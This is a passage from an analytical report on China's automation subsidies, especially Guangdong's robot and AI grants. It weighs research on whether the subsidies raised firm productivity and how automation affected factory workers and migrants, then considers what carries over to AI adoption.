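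Their interviews with managers are more informative about subsidies, which typically refunded 10 to 30% of the price of the equipment. A personnel manager at a multinational said the company "would have automated anyway". The paperwork had deterred the owner of a private machinery company from applying. The head of a robot company complained that the subsidies had hurt domestic robot makers, because customers could now afford German and Japanese machines.

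### Did subsidies make companies more productive?

To judge a subsidy, researchers need to estimate what its recipients would have done without it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in firms that took part in a programme with the change in similar firms that did not. Suppose a province gives automation grants to 100 factories:

| Output per worker (thousand yuan) | Before | After | Change |
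|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factories with a grant | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Similar factories without one | 480 | 550 | +70 |
| **Estimated effect of the grant** | | | **+30** |

In this comparison, the grant accounts for 30,000 yuan of the recipients' gain of 100,000 yuan per worker, because the other factories gained 70,000 yuan per worker without a grant. An official who looked only at the recipients would credit the grant with the full 100,000 yuan.

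But the remaining 30,000 measures the grant's effect only if both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Officials often choose companies that are already doing well. If the chosen factories had gained 90,000 yuan in the period before the grants and the others 65,000, the gap was already 25,000, and the grant may have added only 5,000. Researchers try to correct for this by matching each recipient with a firm of similar size, industry and profit, but they can't match on things that don't appear in the accounts, such as a capable new manager or an upcoming large order.

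This problem affects most research on China's smart-manufacturing pilots, factories that the government selects as models for others. In *Going green and profitable*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues combined matching with difference-in-differences and found that pilots increased companies' profitability and environmental innovation. *Linkage between Intelligent Manufacturing and Enterprise Industrial Chains*, using data on listed manufacturers from 2007 to 2023, reports closer ties between pilot companies and their supply chains, especially in high-tech and non-state firms. Both results are encouraging, but the government chose the pilots because they looked promising. Guangdong chooses its "benchmark projects" similarly, so a simple comparison of winners with other factories would overstate the grants' benefits.

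Branstetter and Li, in *Does Made in China 2025 Work for China?*, studied the 2015 national plan to upgrade manufacturing. According to SCCEI's summary, they counted a listed firm as affected if its annual reports mentioned the plan, and used a narrower group for firms that also disclosed related government funding. They found that affected firms seemed to receive more innovation subsidies. Firms effectively selected themselves into the affected group, though, and those that write about a government plan in their annual reports may simply be better at winning grants. Gao, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Research on the Impact of Smart Manufacturing Policies on Firms' Technological Catching-up*, found that the same plan significantly increased innovation at listed manufacturers between 2009 and 2022. But more innovation doesn't necessarily make a factory more productive. Howell (2017), in *Picking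 'winners' in China*, matched subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones and found that subsidies promoted innovation in high-tech industries but reduced firms' economic performance in both high-tech and low-tech industries.

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) has the most detailed evidence on productivity. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive, which rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The researchers used a language model and manual checks to sort 500,735 subsidy records by purpose. They then estimated and tracked each company's total factor productivity, the part of its sales that its workers, capital and materials don't explain.

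Companies that received more subsidies did not become more productive. When a company's subsidies doubled in one year, its estimated productivity was about 0.8% lower that year. Subsidies for upgrading industry and equipment, the category closest to Guangdong's AI grants, had no clear effect in the year they were paid or the next two years.

This does not prove that equipment grants fail. The researchers call their analysis largely descriptive. They also found that subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, so some of the negative result may come from weak firms getting weaker. The estimates are also imprecise: the effect of doubling an upgrading subsidy, in the year it was paid, could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.5% loss to a 0.7% gain. For a company with sales of 1 billion yuan, a grant of 3 million equals only 0.3% of sales, so even a well-spent grant might raise productivity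 by less than this method could detect. The sample also excludes unlisted companies, which include nearly all small manufacturers.

The same researchers heard in interviews in three eastern cities that many firms hire agents to find subsidies and prepare applications, usually for a percentage of the money. Some managers may hardly know which programmes their company benefits from. If so, a grant might not change their plans. Guangdong's audits of finished AI projects wouldn't prevent this, because an agent could still prepare an application for a system the company had bought for its own reasons.

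Studies of Innofund, a national fund for small technology companies, reached different results depending on their method. Branstetter and colleagues note in their review that studies matching recipients with similar firms found that the grants increased patents, exports and productivity. Another team obtained the fund's internal records and used a better method, regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the cut-off score with those just below it. These firms are nearly identical apart from the grant, and the team found no improvement in survival, patenting or venture funding. Guangdong's industry department could commission the same kind of study if the experts who compare its AI projects give them scores.

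### What happened to workers

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed 7,098 wage earners outside farming from 2010 to 2016, using a national survey that interviewed the same people every two years. They had no data on which workers had a robot in their factory, so they estimated each city's exposure to robots:

*exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000) × (robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide)*

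If the number of robots in electronics rises from 2 to 12 per thousand workers, exposure rises by 3 robots per thousand workers in a city where 30% of jobs were in electronics in 2000, but by only 0.5 in a city where the share was 5%. The researchers can then compare what happened to similar workers in the two cities.

But factories may buy robots because business is booming or because wages are rising, and either would affect workers directly. The researchers therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from better technology. For a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, they found:

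| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---:|
| Likelihood of having a job | –5.4 percentage points |
| Likelihood of being unemployed | +4.3 percentage points |
| Hourly earnings | –7.8% |
| Monthly hours of those still employed | +8.0% |
| Annual earnings of those still employed | No clear change |

The likelihood of having a job fell most, by 7.2 percentage points, among workers with no more than a middle-school education. It fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59, and more of them retired early. Younger workers were more likely to take technical training. The researchers found no significant effect on employment among workers with at least three years of college.

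The results on pay are less certain than those on jobs. They cover only 2010 to 2014 and 3,874 people, because income data for many workers are missing from the 2016 survey. The researchers also calculated hourly earnings by dividing pay by hours, so hourly earnings would fall if a factory demanded longer shifts for the same monthly pay. Workers would be worse off in that case, even though their monthly pay had not been cut.

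The evidence that robots caused the job losses is fairly convincing, although it can't rule out every other cause. Cities with a lot of electronics manufacturing also faced competition from Vietnam and changes in world trade, which could also have reduced employment. But the main results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for trade and foreign investment, or when they left out electronics.

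The results of Wu and Sun's survey seem at first to conflict with those from Guangdong. In the survey, 87% of firms said automation had led to no layoffs, and only 2% of workers said they had lost a job or been moved to another position because of technology in the past two years. Among workers who had seen automation in their department, 28% reported higher pay and 7% lower pay, more than half said their work had become less dangerous, and 63% said it had become less strenuous.

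Wu and Sun questioned workers who still had factory jobs, while Giuntella and colleagues kept following people after they lost theirs. Managers also told Wu and Sun that they preferred to cut jobs by not replacing workers who left, which avoids disputes over dismissals. A factory with 300 workers that loses 31% of them a year, the average in the Employer-Employee Survey, can shed 93 jobs in a year without dismissing anyone. Firms in Wu and Sun's survey estimated that a typical robot system could replace 4.2 workers, so this factory could install 22 systems and truthfully report no layoffs, but the people it would otherwise have hired would lose out.

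Job losses can also occur at other companies. Wu and Sun cite research from France and Spain in which firms that automated kept or added workers while competitors that did not automate lost them. A survey of the successful firms would also miss these losses.

### Inside the factories

Sharif and Huang's fieldwork gives a closer view of managers' decisions. In late 2015, they visited eight factories in Dongguan that used robots and four robot suppliers. The city had subsidised half of the factories.

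A maker of bicycle and motorcycle helmets had spent 4.5 million yuan on upgrades and cut its workforce from 93 to 36. Assuming each worker cost 50,000 yuan a year, the company saved 2.85 million yuan a year and recovered its investment in about 19 months. A 15% subsidy would have shortened that to 16 months, which would probably not have changed the decision of an owner who already found 19 months attractive.

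The company also said its productivity had doubled and its defects had fallen. If each worker made twice as many helmets, 36 workers would produce only 77% of the old output. The company may have meant something else by productivity, or it may have made fewer helmets.

Another factory cut its production lines from 20 workers to three and moved the others to quality control. Sharif and Huang (2019), in *Industrial automation in China's "Workshop of the world"*, concluded that subsidies played only a minor role in firms' decisions to automate. The main reasons were competition and the wish to employ fewer people, raise output, improve quality and reduce accidents. Some workers received training for better jobs, while others lost their jobs or moved to less skilled work.

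For *Upgrading China through Automation* (2022), the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei interviewed 92 officials, managers and workers in Guangdong's electronics industry between 2017 and 2019. She found that local governments set numerical targets for replacing workers with robots and relied on manufacturers to meet them. Most manufacturers discovered the limits of robots but kept exaggerating what the robots could do, because local governments rewarded the firms with money and status.

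*Upgrading China Through Automation* (Than, 2021), a summary of an early draft, reports that managers said some companies had cheated to obtain subsidies and contracts. Others had installed subsidised robots but found they couldn't assemble small, delicate parts. New phone models came out so often that engineers had to keep redesigning the lines, which was expensive. Managers praised the robots to officials and journalists but privately admired their workers' dexterity.

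Lei's interviews can't show how common any of this was, and electronics assembly is unusually difficult for robots. But managers had little reason to invent stories about fraud in their own industry, and their accounts suggest that counting robots can be misleading, because a city could meet its target with machines that stood idle.

### The dispute over jobs

Officials argue that machines do jobs that factories can't find enough people to fill. China's population aged 15 to 64 began to shrink in 2015. In Wu and Sun's survey, 93% of firms had trouble recruiting, and one manager said attendance at his city's annual manufacturing job fair had halved in 2015 and again in 2016. He Yu argued that automation moved workers from heavy, dirty jobs into technical ones, and that other companies immediately hired the few who left.

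Critics question both the labour shortage and the claim that automation turned out well for workers. Made in China Journal's *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?* reports that four firms with figures from before and after automation had cut their production-line workforce by 67 to 85%. It also reports that 190,000 workers had been cut under Dongguan's subsidy scheme by early 2017, nearly twice the city's estimated shortage of 100,000 in 2015.

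That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the shortage is the number of unfilled jobs at one time, while the cuts accumulated over more than two years. New vacancies also keep appearing, since nearly a third of the city's workers quit every year. The 190,000 may also be a count of positions rather than people, as the earlier 71,000 probably was. The same article acknowledges that robots had not left large numbers of workers unemployed.

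Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, cites media reports that the number of workers in Dongguan fell by 200,000 in three years. Automation can't explain all of this decline. Managers told Lei that Guangdong needed fewer workers mainly because companies had moved production to Vietnam and other cheaper countries.

The critics are more convincing when they argue that migrant workers bear the risk. Millions of Guangdong's factory workers come from other parts of China and lack a local household registration, or *hukou* (户口), which determines access to public services. Most can't send their children to local state schools, and many have no formal contract. In Shenzhen, employers had to contribute 6% of a local worker's salary to medical insurance but could pay 0.5% or less for a migrant.

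Wu and Sun found that migrants worried less than local workers about losing their jobs to machines. About 30% of the difference came from migrants' greater confidence that they could easily find another job that was no worse. Many also had land at home to fall back on. A worker with no contract, few benefits and children living hundreds of kilometres away also has less to lose from a layoff. The fact that migrants worried less is therefore poor evidence that automation was harmless.

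Workers in their thirties, who had families to support, worried most in Lei's interviews, while those in their forties were largely indifferent because they expected to go home and retire soon. Yet Giuntella and colleagues found the largest job losses among people aged 45 to 59. Some may have retired early by choice, but the rise in unemployment suggests that many wanted to keep working. In an earlier version of the research, the team found that affected households kept up their spending by borrowing 10% more.

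Officials told Lei that unskilled migrants would eventually return to their home provinces if machines replaced them. This would make the problem look smaller in Guangdong than it is, because a worker who goes back to a village in Hunan or Guangxi leaves Guangdong's labour market, and the home province has to help if the worker needs support.

Current policy contains the same tension. In its August 2025 Opinions, the State Council encourages using AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, but also asks for assessments of the risk to jobs and for more training. Guangdong's March 2026 plan for one-person companies could create work for founders while reducing the demand for employees. If the province published the job losses that its grant applicants have to report, outsiders could check official claims about employment much better than they could in Dongguan.

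### What carries over from robots to AI

As with robots, subsidies will probably matter less to factory owners than wages, orders and staff turnover. Large companies are again likely to adopt AI first, especially as the grant rules favour large projects.

Companies will probably be tempted to exaggerate their use of AI too, and this is easier to do with AI than with robots. An inspector can see whether a robot is moving, but needs much longer to find out whether staff use a piece of software. If cities press companies to meet an adoption rate, managers will have the same reason to satisfy them as Lei's interviewees had.

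The findings on particular jobs apply less well to AI. Robots spread in factories with a lot of manual work, and Cheng and colleagues found no link between robot use and routine work in general. AI inspection replaces workers who check products by eye. In 2015, one Dongguan factory gave this job to workers its machines had replaced, and Sharif and Huang warned at the time that machines might soon take over quality control as well. Those workers could now face automation a second time.

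Agents and language models put office workers at risk too. The spread of robots did little harm to workers with a college education, but many of them process orders, write code, design products or answer customers, and AI can now do a growing share of that work. The robot studies are therefore a poor guide to which workers AI will affect most. They also can't show how quickly AI will affect them, because a factory has to buy and install each robot separately, while a company can give an agent to every office worker within days.

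Wu and Sun attribute the lack of layoffs partly to rapidly growing demand. Consumer and government spending in China rose from $2.9 trillion in 2010 to $7.3 trillion in 2018, so factories could automate and still need their workers. Guangdong's industry, however, grew by only 3% in 2025, and much of the recovery in 2026 came from AI hardware. A clothing or furniture factory that adopts AI while its orders are flat would need fewer people. Leaving vacancies unfilled would help protect its current staff, but young people looking for their first job would find fewer openings.

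Research on these effects is slow. Giuntella and colleagues published results in 2024 from data that ended in 2016. At that pace, a comparable study of AI in Guangdong's factories, with data ending in 2026, would appear in 2034, four years after the current Five-Year Plan ends. The province could get answers sooner by giving researchers its records of successful and rejected grant applications, linked to the firms' tax and employment data.
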